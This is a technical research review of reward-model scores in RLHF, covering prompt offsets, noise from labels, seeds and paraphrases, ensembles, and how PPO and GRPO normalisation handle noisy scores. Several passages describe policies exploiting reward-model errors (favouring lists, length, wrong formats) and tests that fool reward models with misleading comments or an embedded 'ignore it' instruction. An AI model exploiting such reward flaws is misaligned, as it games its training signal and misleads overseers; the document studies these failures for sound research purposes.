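The prompt-free reward r₂ depends only on the response, while the prompt-related reward r₁ depends on both the prompt and the response. Averaging a response's score over many prompts can give a poor estimate of r₂ because a single extreme prompt can dominate the average. Suppose response A leads response B by 10 points under one prompt and trails it by 0.5 under each of nine others. A's average lead is 0.55, even though B scores higher under nine of the ten prompts. Averaging the implied preference probabilities instead gives A a 44 percent chance of being preferred.

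Mao and colleagues therefore define the split through preferences, using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They use the prompt-free gap to decide which training pairs to prioritise, and report that the resulting reward models generalise better and lead to better-aligned policies.

This is the most direct evidence here about individual prompts, because the researchers changed the prompt and kept the responses fixed. The gaps varied too little. If preferences depend on the prompt but score gaps do not, a one-point gap represents different strengths of preference on different prompts. But gaps do not always stay fixed, since they shifted when Demir and colleagues changed only the race or gender in a prompt.

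### Mixing datasets with conflicting preferences

In earlier work, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, 2023) trained reward models on five preference datasets, separately and together. The datasets cover helpfulness, harmlessness, open-ended assistant conversations, answers to web research questions and summaries. When models trained on different datasets scored the same harmlessness pairs, the mean and spread of their score gaps differed considerably, so a one-point gap from one model was not equivalent to a one-point gap from another.

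Zeng and colleagues also describe "over-rewarding", in which a reward model gives some responses extreme scores. They say each score combines preferences shared by all the datasets with a drift towards the preferences of particular datasets, and the Bradley–Terry loss enlarges both. Their own counts of unusually large gaps mostly suggest that mixing conflicting datasets narrows the gaps, although this explanation might imply the opposite. The table gives the mean of these outlying gaps among correctly ordered test pairs.

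| Base model | Test set | Trained on the matching dataset | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Helpful | 0.866 | 0.628 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Harmless | 0.852 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Helpful | 0.852 | 0.624 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Harmless | 0.833 | 0.602 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Helpful | 1.145 | 1.054 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Harmless | 1.070 | 1.206 |

Mixing reduced the outlying gaps in five of six comparisons. One would expect conflicting labels to produce smaller gaps. Suppose 90 percent of annotators in one dataset prefer the more detailed answer, but only 40 percent do in another of equal size. A model that cannot tell the datasets apart fits the average, 65 percent, with a gap of 0.62. The correct gaps would be 2.20 for the first dataset and −0.41 for the second.

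A smaller gap can still be less well calibrated. For the 7-billion-parameter model, mixing raised the average expected calibration error from 0.033 to 0.057, even though average accuracy rose slightly. The results show that the choice of data changes what a point means, but not that mixing generally inflates gaps.

### From categories to single prompts

Hong and colleagues compared test sets, Xie and colleagues compared benchmark categories, and Zeng and colleagues compared datasets. We can reasonably infer that the unit also varies between prompts within these groups, but their measurements do not show whether it does or by how much. The agreement-rate argument is mathematically firmer, because any model that fits different preference rates must have different score gaps. Separate data are needed to determine how much of the variation in those rates comes from quality and how much from noise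 or taste.

Measuring the preference unit on one prompt would take several responses and many labels for each pair. Researchers could then estimate the unit from the slope of the observed log-odds against the model's score gaps. The labels would be expensive. If 75 percent of annotators prefer the first response in a pair, the true log-odds is 1.10. Ten independent labels estimate it with a standard error of about 0.73, and a hundred labels reduce the error to about 0.23. With one label per pair, researchers have to average over many prompts, which hides the differences between prompts that they would need to measure.

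## How far scores move when quality has not changed

A trained reward model gives the same text almost exactly the same score every time. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recomputed three models' scores on a second type of graphics card at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more. Noise comes from factors that should not affect the score, such as which annotator labelled a pair, which random seed was used in training, or how a user phrased a request. Researchers isolate one source by holding the others fixed.

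| Source of noise | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | prompts, responses, training procedure and seed | the annotators, and so which response they mark as preferred |
| Seed | training data and procedure | random starting weights and the order of the data |
| Prompt wording | reward model, response, meaning of the prompt | the words of the prompt |
| Response form | reward model, prompt, content of the response | length, layout, tone |

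Label noise affects the scores through training. Some labels are mistakes, and others come from pairs on which people really disagree. One label per pair is not enough to tell these cases apart.

Several people rated each response in HelpSteer2, so the dataset can be used to estimate how noisy the ratings are. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the ratings' reliability, meaning the fraction of their variation that would recur with different raters, at 0.73 for an average of three raters. For a single rater, the estimates range from 0.48 to 0.78, and the highest uses only the three raters per response who agreed best. At 0.48, about half the variation in single ratings is noise. Training cancels some of this noise by averaging over similar pairs. Measuring how much remains in the scores would require collecting the labels again and retraining with the same seed.

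### Why comparisons across prompts are more exposed

Write the score as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + u(x) + v(x, y)

where q is the score the response deserves on a common scale, u is an error shared by all responses to the prompt and v is an error specific to the response. Let u have variance a and v have variance e, and suppose that all the errors are independent. For two responses to one prompt, u cancels, and the error in the score gap is v₁ − v₂, with variance

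2e

For responses to two different prompts, the error is u₁ − u₂ + v₁ − v₂, with variance

2(a + e)

If a is the variance of the error shared by all responses to a prompt and e is the variance of the error specific to each response, then when a equals e, comparing responses across prompts rather than within one doubles the variance of the error in their score difference. The typical error grows by a factor of about 1.4. Suppose one response deserves a score one point higher than another, e is 0.25 and the errors follow a normal distribution. The reward model then puts the two in the wrong order 8 percent of the time if they answer the same prompt. If they answer different prompts, it does so 16 percent of the time when a equals e and 24 percent of the time when a is three times e.

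The prompt offset belongs in u even though it is fixed after training, because an unknown constant is still an error for anyone comparing prompts. Similar prompts probably have similar values of u. If those values have correlation ρ, the variance becomes 2(a(1 − ρ) + e), so comparing two algebra questions should be safer than comparing an algebra question with a poem.

One experiment suggests that a and e are of similar size. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses paired with the wrong prompts and found that swapping one wrong prompt for another moved the score about as much as swapping one response for another. No response answers a wrong prompt well, so quality can explain little of the variation between prompts. This is only a rough indication, because mismatched text is unusual input for a reward model and the responses differed in real quality as well as in error.

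### Retraining with another seed

The largest seed experiment, from 2023, used models that are small by current standards. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

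On held-out preference pairs the 25 models looked interchangeable. At each size, their accuracies on summarisation and on helpful dialogue had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. Their choices differed much more:

| Number of candidate responses | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, shared pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78–81% | 86–90% | 50% |
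| 16 | 39–45% | 55–70% | 6% |

Two reward models can be equally accurate and still disagree, because each can be wrong on 30 percent of pairs without being wrong on the same ones. The disagreement grows with the number of candidates, since a larger set offers more chances for an error to raise a response's score enough to rank it first.

With the 770-million-parameter summarisation reward models, a single random response scored 0.79 on average. The best of 64 responses scored 2.91 under the reward model used to select it, but 2.35 under models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared under those models. Under other models with the same pretraining seed as the selecting model, the response scored 2.74, so those models had many of the same errors.

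Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and compared how the reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds.

Reward models built on newer base models still show seed noise. In 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the logged configuration of 1.7-billion-parameter reward models built on Qwen3 to retrain them. The retrained models ordered 15 to 19 percent of same-prompt pairs differently from the originals. T5 models that shared a pretraining seed disagreed on 10 to 14 percent of such pairs, but the datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

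All these figures describe how responses to one prompt are ranked, so they reflect e but not a. Part of the prompt offset can come from a model's starting weights, so a new seed could also raise or lower all the scores for a prompt, though neither experiment measured this.

### Rewording the prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also scored responses under three paraphrases of each prompt. For seven reward models, differences between the paraphrases accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of the total variance in scores, so rewording typically moved a score by 10 to 22 percent of the scores' overall standard deviation.

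A stricter test is whether rankings stay the same when prompts are reworded. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. They wrote one prompt to suit each response and paraphrased each prompt twice. A reward model counts as consistent on a set only if it ranks the four responses identically under all three wordings. Zhou and Li measure accuracy separately, because a consistent ranking can still be wrong. The most accurate scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, preferred the matching response in 70 percent of pairs. The best of the 24 models they tested ranked the matching response first among the four only 49 percent of the time.

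Rankings can change between wordings even if paraphrasing adds little variance. In the Poolwise test, paraphrasing accounted for 3 percent of the Skywork model's score variance, while differences among responses to the same prompt accounted for about 47 percent. If the wording affected each response independently and the errors were normally distributed, a 3 percent share would reverse the order of about one pair in nine between two wordings. Four responses form six pairs, and reversing any of them changes the ranking. If rewording instead shifted the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, it would reverse no pairs but would still distort comparisons across prompts. The published figure does not separate these two effects.

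### Changing the form of the response

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench's test pairs. Most of these transformations should not change which response in a pair is better. The table gives within-prompt accuracy for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the seven scalar models tested.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
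| A random social-media handle added to the text | 92% | 90% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| The preferred response quoted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% | 82% |
| A language model's paraphrase of the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Answer formats swapped between right and wrong mathematics solutions | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of wrong code | 93% | 22% |

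Some of the fall under paraphrasing may reflect real changes in quality, since a rewrite can repair a flaw or add one, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. The last two rows have clearer causes. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, scores fell for the correct solutions and rose for the wrong ones, so the models had been rewarding the box. The accuracy of 22 percent is also far below chance, which shows that the error is consistent.

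Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed scores drastically but barely changed accuracy. This happens when the scores of both responses move together, which is harmless for best-of-n but not for a global threshold. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites only the surface of the preferred response, then records how far the score gap moves and whether it changes sign. This measure is finer than accuracy, but it would also miss a shift common to both responses.

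To make scores more stable, Wu and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 ratings with the loss

( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

where s is the human rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of the response and α is 10. The average loss of accuracy under the transformations fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary chat and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning, although the model had seen only paraphrases. Its accuracy on the original chat pairs also fell, from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. The added term acts on the scores and not just on their order, so it penalises shifts that a pairwise loss would ignore. But it covers only rewording of the response. Paraphrasing prompts worked less well in preliminary experiments, so the wording of the prompt remains unconstrained.

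The scores of more recent models still depend on form. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them near the top of current leaderboards. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in scoring it above a direct wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percent. A hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one, even if hedging arguably makes it slightly worse.

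Such errors can also become prompt-level errors, as with the worked steps in mathematics answers. If good answers to medical questions usually hedge, a penalty on hedging lowers nearly all the scores on those questions.

### Similar prompts that need different answers

A reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly stable under rewording, so tests of stability need a counterpart in which the score ought to change. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, paired near-identical instructions that have different answers. Instruction A might ask for the primary colours in subtractive colour models, and B for those in additive ones. Let a and b be the correct answers. The researchers made two checks:

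- response consistency: r(A, a) > r(A, b)
- instruction consistency: r(A, a) > r(B, a)

Reward models built on LLaMA-7B passed the response check 53.6 percent of the time and the instruction check 49.4 percent, where guessing gives 50. Three of the paper's authors, voting as human judges on 100 examples, reached 82.8 and 81.7 percent.

The instruction check compares scores across prompts, so a model could fail it because of an arbitrary offset alone. The quantity

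[ r(A, a) − r(A, b) ] − [ r(B, a) − r(B, b) ]

cancels both offsets and would be a fairer test of whether a pairwise model connects answers to questions. The offset does not explain the poor response consistency, however, since that check stays within one prompt.

Current models do better on a related but easier test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and under four random others. Five reward models with about 8 billion parameters scored 88 to 99 percent of responses highest under the right prompt, where chance is 20 percent. When the replacement prompts concerned a related task, the average score still fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. This is consistent with the finding by Mao and colleagues that the gap between two responses' scores hardly changes when the prompt does, because a wrong prompt can lower both scores by a similar amount.

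### What ensembles reduce

Suppose each reward model's error has a part common to all the models, with variance s, and an independent part with variance v. The average of k models has error variance

s + v/k

With s equal to v, five models cut the variance from 2v to 1.2v, and no number of models can bring it below v.

This matches what Eisenstein and colleagues found. They used five-member ensembles of their largest models to pick the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary samples from the policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed and 90.0 percent for one whose members differed in pretraining seed. Members with different pretraining share fewer errors, so averaging their scores removes more of the error.

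The remaining errors became obvious after reinforcement learning. About 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Training against individual members of the ensemble led to similar changes, so disagreement among the members did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members differ on responses similar to their training data but extrapolate in the same direction on responses far from it. The same limit applies to any method that treats disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, including those that withhold preference labels when models disagree.

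Averaging scores from several reward models might reduce some of the biases that Fein and colleagues measured, such as length bias. An older model favoured long correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected, so these errors could partly cancel. But all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and averaging would preserve that preference.

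Fein and colleagues removed part of it in another way. They subtracted the average hidden state of direct answers from that of hedged answers, then deleted the component of each hidden state along the resulting direction before the scoring head. This reduced the biases concerning hedging, length and answer position, but those concerning flattery and the style of particular language models persisted. The method requires a person to decide beforehand which feature should not count.

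Different reward models can also make the same errors on the same prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at their median length. All 17 models they compared scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, which is within sampling error. An ensemble of all 17 models would still score responses to long prompts too low.

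### Denoising a single model

An ensemble multiplies the cost of scoring, so Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, instead add a small network to one frozen reward model. The network takes the model's hidden state h and a candidate score r, and returns a number f(h, r) that is higher when the two fit together. It defines a distribution over scores,

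p(r | h) ∝ exp f(h, r)

which can be broad for ambiguous responses and narrow for clear ones.

The training targets are the frozen model's own scores on its preference pairs. Lochab and Zhang first discard the roughly 25 percent of pairs that the model ranks differently from the labels. For each remaining response, they add a little random noise to the score and train the network to distinguish the result from other scores drawn around the original. To score a new response, the method starts from the frozen model's score and moves it step by step towards a higher f. If that score lies outside −2 to 2, the method starts from a random value within that range.

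On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the average result rose from 42.7 to 46.0 percent, while three kinds of ensemble scored 41.1 to 41.9 percent. The gain was 6.0 points on harmlessness pairs but 0.3 on best-of-n selection for helpfulness.

These results suggest that smoothing the scores of similar responses removes some erratic errors. But human labels are used only in the filter, which checks only the order of each pair. A bias towards confident answers therefore stays in the targets whenever the pair is still in the right order. Prompt offsets always stay, so training does not move different prompts towards a common zero. In the discarded quarter of the data, either the reward model or the annotator may have been wrong about each pair.

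## What policy optimisation does with uneven and noisy scores

Reinforcement learning turns each score into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of a response. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update for response y to prompt x is proportional to

( r(x, y) − b(x) ) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that raises that probability, and b(x) is a baseline. The advantage is the difference in brackets.

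A prompt offset has no effect on this update when averaged over every response the policy could write. The probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by the offset still gives zero. The offset doesn't change the goal of training either. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the frozen copy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. An offset multiplies every result by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The unit does change the goal, because doubling every score on one prompt has the same effect as halving β on that prompt.

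In practice, an update uses only one or a few responses per prompt. Whether the offset reaches the policy then depends on the baseline.

### PPO has to learn the offset

PPO's baseline is the value function's prediction of the score. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They call an algorithm invariant if equivalent rewards always produce identical updates from the same responses. They prove that DPO with labels from the reward model and their own method, P3O, are invariant, but that PPO is not when its value function starts from the same weights for both rewards.

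The earlier prompt B has scores of 0.5 and −1.5. If the value function correctly predicts their average, −0.5, the advantages are +1 and −1. If an offset then adds 3 to both scores, the value function still predicts −0.5 at first, so the advantages become +4 and +2. PPO then raises the probability of both responses, including the worse one.

To restore the original advantages, the value function has to satisfy

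V′(x) − V(x) = C(x)

where V is the correct prediction under the first reward and V′ under the second. It must learn this constant for every prompt, although the constant carries no information about preferences. It must also learn it at every position in the response, because PPO updates individual tokens and the value function predicts the final score from each partial response.

Until it has done so, the last tokens of a response get most of the spurious reward or penalty. PPO passes the final score back through the tokens with a discount, and Wu and colleagues show that the offset's contribution shrinks by a constant factor with each step away from the end. With a factor of 0.95, a token ten steps before the end receives about 60 percent of the offset, and one a hundred steps before receives less than 1 percent.

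Subtracting one constant from all scores, such as their average over a dataset, removes only the part of the offset that all prompts share. Starting the value function from the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, may help more. Two equivalent reward models would then give different starting value functions, so the theorem's condition of identical starting weights would not hold. But the reward model learned to score complete responses, so its output halfway through a response may not predict the final score well.

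P3O avoids the problem by sampling two responses to each prompt and using each one's score as the baseline for the other. Before clipping, which limits the size of an update, this gives

½ ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ∇ log( π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) )

Only the score gap appears, so the offset cancels without any learning.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, using policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters. They tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for the other methods, and they doubled PPO's batch so that every method used the same number of responses. On the dialogue data, GPT-4 chose P3O's responses over PPO's 57.0 percent of the time. P3O's average reward was −0.30, against −0.61 for PPO, but P3O's policy moved further from the starting policy (a KL divergence of 9.8 against 7.0).

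These results don't show how much harm the offset does. P3O also drops the value function and treats a response as a single action instead of a series of tokens, and either change could explain the gain. A direct test would train PPO twice, on two rewards that differ only by an offset, and compare the resulting policies. The theorem proves that individual updates would differ, but a value function that learns quickly could make the final policies nearly the same.

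### The group mean and the standard deviation

GRPO centres the scores by subtracting the group's mean score from each one. An offset raises each score and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels exactly. With two responses, the centred scores are plus and minus half the gap between the original scores, and the update is the same as P3O's apart from clipping and a constant factor. Centring also removes other errors that all the responses share, such as the lower scores for long prompts, but not errors specific to one response.

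Dividing by the group's standard deviation then removes the unit, which can correct a distortion. In the earlier example, the same difference in quality could produce a gap of 0.41 for two poems and 2.20 for two factual answers. Without the division, the factual answers' advantages would be more than five times as large as the poems', whereas dividing gives both pairs +1 and −1.

But scores on a prompt can also be close together because the responses are about equally good. Consider two groups of four responses:

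| | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages | Implied preference, best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.014 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | 51% |
| Group 2 | 0, 2, −2, 0 | 1.41 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | 98% |

The advantages are identical, although the reward model has almost no preference in group 1 and a strong one in group 2. If each score carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reward model would reverse a true gap of 0.04 about 39 percent of the time and practically never reverse a gap of 4. The whole spread in group 1 could be noise, yet it moves the policy as much as the spread in group 2.

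The division also weakens the KL penalty relative to the scores in group 1. GRPO usually adds this penalty as a separate term, so dividing the scores by 0.014 makes them about 70 times larger but leaves the penalty unchanged. The policy can then drift much further for the same gain in raw score. In group 2, the division makes the penalty slightly stronger relative to the scores.

Dividing each prompt's scores by their spread gives more weight in a batch to prompts with closely spaced scores, but it does not change the ratio of signal to noise on any prompt. Whether the extra weight helps depends on why the scores are close, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

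### Evidence on whether to divide

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most relevant experiment for Bradley–Terry scores. It models each score as a true value plus noise of variance τ², so the observed variance on a prompt is roughly the variance of the true values plus τ². If τ² is 0.01 on two prompts whose true values have variances of 0.0001 and 1, noise makes up about 99 percent of the observed variance on the first prompt and 1 percent on the second. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation gives the advantages on both prompts the same variance, whereas without that division the first prompt's advantages would have about a hundredth of the variance of the second's.

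Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with Athene-RM-8B as the reward model, sampling eight responses per prompt. They ran plain GRPO and two versions that multiply the score by a measure of how much a response differs from the rest of its group. One version counts four-word sequences that occur in no other response, and the other uses a classifier to judge whether two responses mean the same thing. They trained each version with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

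| Reward | Division by standard deviation | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | ArenaHard creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | no | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual word sequences | yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × unusual word sequences | no | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
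| Quality × difference in meaning | no | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

The last column is the average number of answers with different meanings when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Dropping the division improved eight of the nine comparisons. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments. On ArenaHard, the uncertainty intervals for the two quality-only policies overlap slightly. For plain GRPO, the gain in diversity was small compared with the drop from the 5.28 distinct answers the model gave before training, so the division was not the main reason that reinforcement learning made its answers more alike.

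Multiplying scores by diversity values makes the ranking of responses depend on the scores' offset. Suppose two responses both score 2, and their diversity values are 1 and 0.5. Their rewards are 2 and 1, so the more distinctive response gets the higher reward. If an offset lowers both scores by 3, the rewards become −1 and −0.5, and the less distinctive response gets the higher reward. Subtracting the group mean after the multiplication does not fix this, because the offset no longer changes every reward by the same amount. Centring the scores before multiplying would remove the dependence on the offset, but every response scoring below the mean would then lose reward for being distinctive.

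Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give a mathematical argument against the division. They assume that each reward contains random noise with mean zero and variance τ². For K responses to one prompt, they show that the expected squared error of the normalised gradient estimate is at least

(1/K) · ( τ² / Var(r) ) · E‖∇ log π‖²

where Var(r) is the variance of the observed rewards on that prompt. *RAGEN-2* describes this minimum error as growing in proportion to 1/Var(r). It can't grow without limit, however, because the observed variance includes the noise, so the ratio τ²/Var(r) is at most 1. In the example with two prompts, the ratio is 0.99 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Without the division, τ² takes the place of the ratio and is 0.01 on both. The division therefore raises the minimum error about a hundredfold on the first prompt and barely changes it on the second.

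The experiments in *RAGEN-2* use rewards from tasks such as puzzles, mathematics and web shopping, not from a learned reward model. A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its noise under the paper's definition is zero and the paper's bound is uninformative. The bound becomes informative if one treats the reward model as a random draw from the models that retraining could have produced. Even then, its errors are more harmful than random noise, because they recur whenever the policy produces a similar response and so do not average out over training.

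Some of the paper's own results also fit poorly with a general case against dividing. Wang, Gui and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division and also changes how the loss treats response length. On FrozenLake, a navigation game in which moves sometimes go in an unintended direction, GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9 percent and Dr. GRPO 23.2 percent. On three tasks without random outcomes, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. If noise were the main concern, Dr. GRPO should have done relatively well on FrozenLake. The change to response length may have contributed to the gap, so this comparison is inconclusive.

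*RAGEN-2* proposes a filter that, before each update, drops the prompts whose rewards vary least. With GRPO, the filter raised success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.1 to 21.1 percent but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9 to 67.9 percent. A separate test made FrozenLake's moves increasingly random. The filter helped at up to 50 percent randomness, but its advantage largely disappeared at 80 percent and above, where a large spread in rewards mostly reflected luck and no longer identified useful prompts. A filter based on the spread of reward model scores would have the same weakness on prompts where the model's errors are large.

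*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues for dividing by the standard deviation when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.1 when p is 0.99. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that the curvature of the training objective on a problem is at most proportional to the reward's variance. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Where it is low, the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so a larger step is safe. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the step larger on problems where the variance, and therefore the curvature, is low.

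Under Ge and colleagues' assumptions, dividing by the standard deviation improves the guaranteed speed of convergence when the standard deviation, averaged over problems and training steps, is below 0.4. The assumptions include a single correct answer per problem, exact gradients and no interference between the updates for different problems. Ge and colleagues found that interference grew during training. They also analyse a version that allows interference and samples problems in proportion to their current standard deviation.

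In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, the methods performed similarly for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the method that divides by each prompt's standard deviation was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The lead then narrowed. A 7-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern when it trained on harder problems. When it already solved most of its training problems, the results were about the same with division by each prompt's standard deviation, division by one standard deviation for the whole batch, or no division.

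A small spread means different things for different kinds of reward, which helps reconcile the results. If one of eight solutions is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. With a reliable checker, that solution is better than the rest, so a large update is reasonable. If eight essays have nearly equal Bradley–Terry scores, the top essay may be highest only because of a scoring error. Li and colleagues also tested binary mathematics rewards and found that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference there, so their evidence against it applies to learned, noisy scores.

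The curvature argument does not strictly need binary rewards, because a small spread in any reward limits how sharply the objective can curve. But the analysis assumes exact gradients and correct rewards, so it leaves out the noise that dividing by a small spread can amplify. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the available evidence therefore favours centring scores without dividing by their spread, though that evidence comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter policy and one reward model.

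To correct partly for units, a developer can add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the highest advantage is 0.18 in group 1 and 1.32 in group 2. The right constant depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which the developer would have to measure first, for example by retraining the reward model with another seed.

### When an offset belongs to a format

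Centring cancels an offset only if every response in the group shares it. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where responses all share an offset in the reward model's training data but no longer all share it once the policy starts to explore.

Suppose every training prompt asks for either an academic paper or a short brief, and both responses in each pair have the requested format. A reward model could add 3 points to any text that reads like an academic paper. Both responses to a paper prompt would gain 3 points and both responses to a brief prompt would gain none. The score gap within each pair would stay the same, and so would the loss.

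During reinforcement learning, the policy may answer a request for a brief with an academic paper, which gains 3 points that the briefs in its group do not. Unless the reward model has learned to deduct at least as much for the wrong format, the paper scores higher than a brief with equally good content. Training pairs in which both responses have the right format do little to teach the reward model this deduction. Without it, the policy learns to write academic papers whatever the prompt requests. Subtracting the group mean does not prevent this, because only some responses in the group get the bonus.

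Wang, Shi and colleagues call this prompt-template bias. They illustrate it with a prompt that asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating in simple language. They scored responses in several formats with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and with a model trained by their own method, prompt bias calibration:

| Response | Ordinary model | With prompt bias calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Technology article about a "Smart Health Plate" | −3.01 | −5.76 |
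| Advertisement | −3.15 | −4.19 |
| Personal reflection | −7.50 | −6.83 |
| Diary-style record | −7.88 | −6.52 |

The ordinary model scores the technology article 0.14 higher than the advertisement, which implies a 53 percent chance that the article is preferred. In a GRPO group of just these two responses, that gap is enough to give the article an advantage of +1 and the advertisement −1. The calibrated model scores the advertisement 1.57 higher than the article, which implies an 83 percent chance that the advertisement is preferred.

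The method adds a second linear layer, the bias head, which reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicts a value C(x). Training adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

η [ ( r(x, y⁺) − C(x) )² + ( r(x, y⁻) − C(x) )² ]

The bias head learns to predict the average score of responses to the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the reward is r(x, y) − C(x).

This subtraction cannot have moved the advertisement into first place. The bias head sees only the prompt, so it subtracts the same amount from every response. The change in order must come from retraining the reward model with the penalty, which one can rewrite as

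η [ 2( m − C(x) )² + ½ Δ² ]

where m is the midpoint of the two scores and Δ is the gap. The first term ties the midpoint to a value that the network can predict from the prompt. The second discourages wide gaps, like the regularisation penalties described earlier. Neither term compares two formats under one prompt, so the formula does not guarantee that a format bonus disappears. If every request for a paper gets papers, the bias head can simply predict the bonus from the prompt.

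Wang, Shi and colleagues report that their method improves on ordinary RLHF and that combining it with a correction for response length improves it further. In the example, the combined version also puts the advertisement first, scoring it 4.48 and the article 2.51. The subtraction should still help PPO, because it removes much of the offset that the value function would otherwise have to learn. A more direct remedy for the format bias would be to add training pairs in which only one response has the requested format. The loss would then depend on any bonus for the wrong format.

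### Stored baselines and win probabilities

Contrastive rewards estimate a prompt's typical score by sampling instead of with a bias head. Before reinforcement learning, the developer samples several responses to each prompt from the starting policy, scores them and stores the mean. The reward during training is

r(x, y) − (1/k) Σⱼ r(x, yⱼ)

where y₁ to yₖ are the stored responses. The offset appears in both terms and cancels exactly, whereas a bias head can mispredict it on some prompts. At the start of training, the expected reward is close to zero on every prompt, so a value function that predicts zero everywhere is already nearly right. Later, it only has to learn how far the policy has improved on each prompt.

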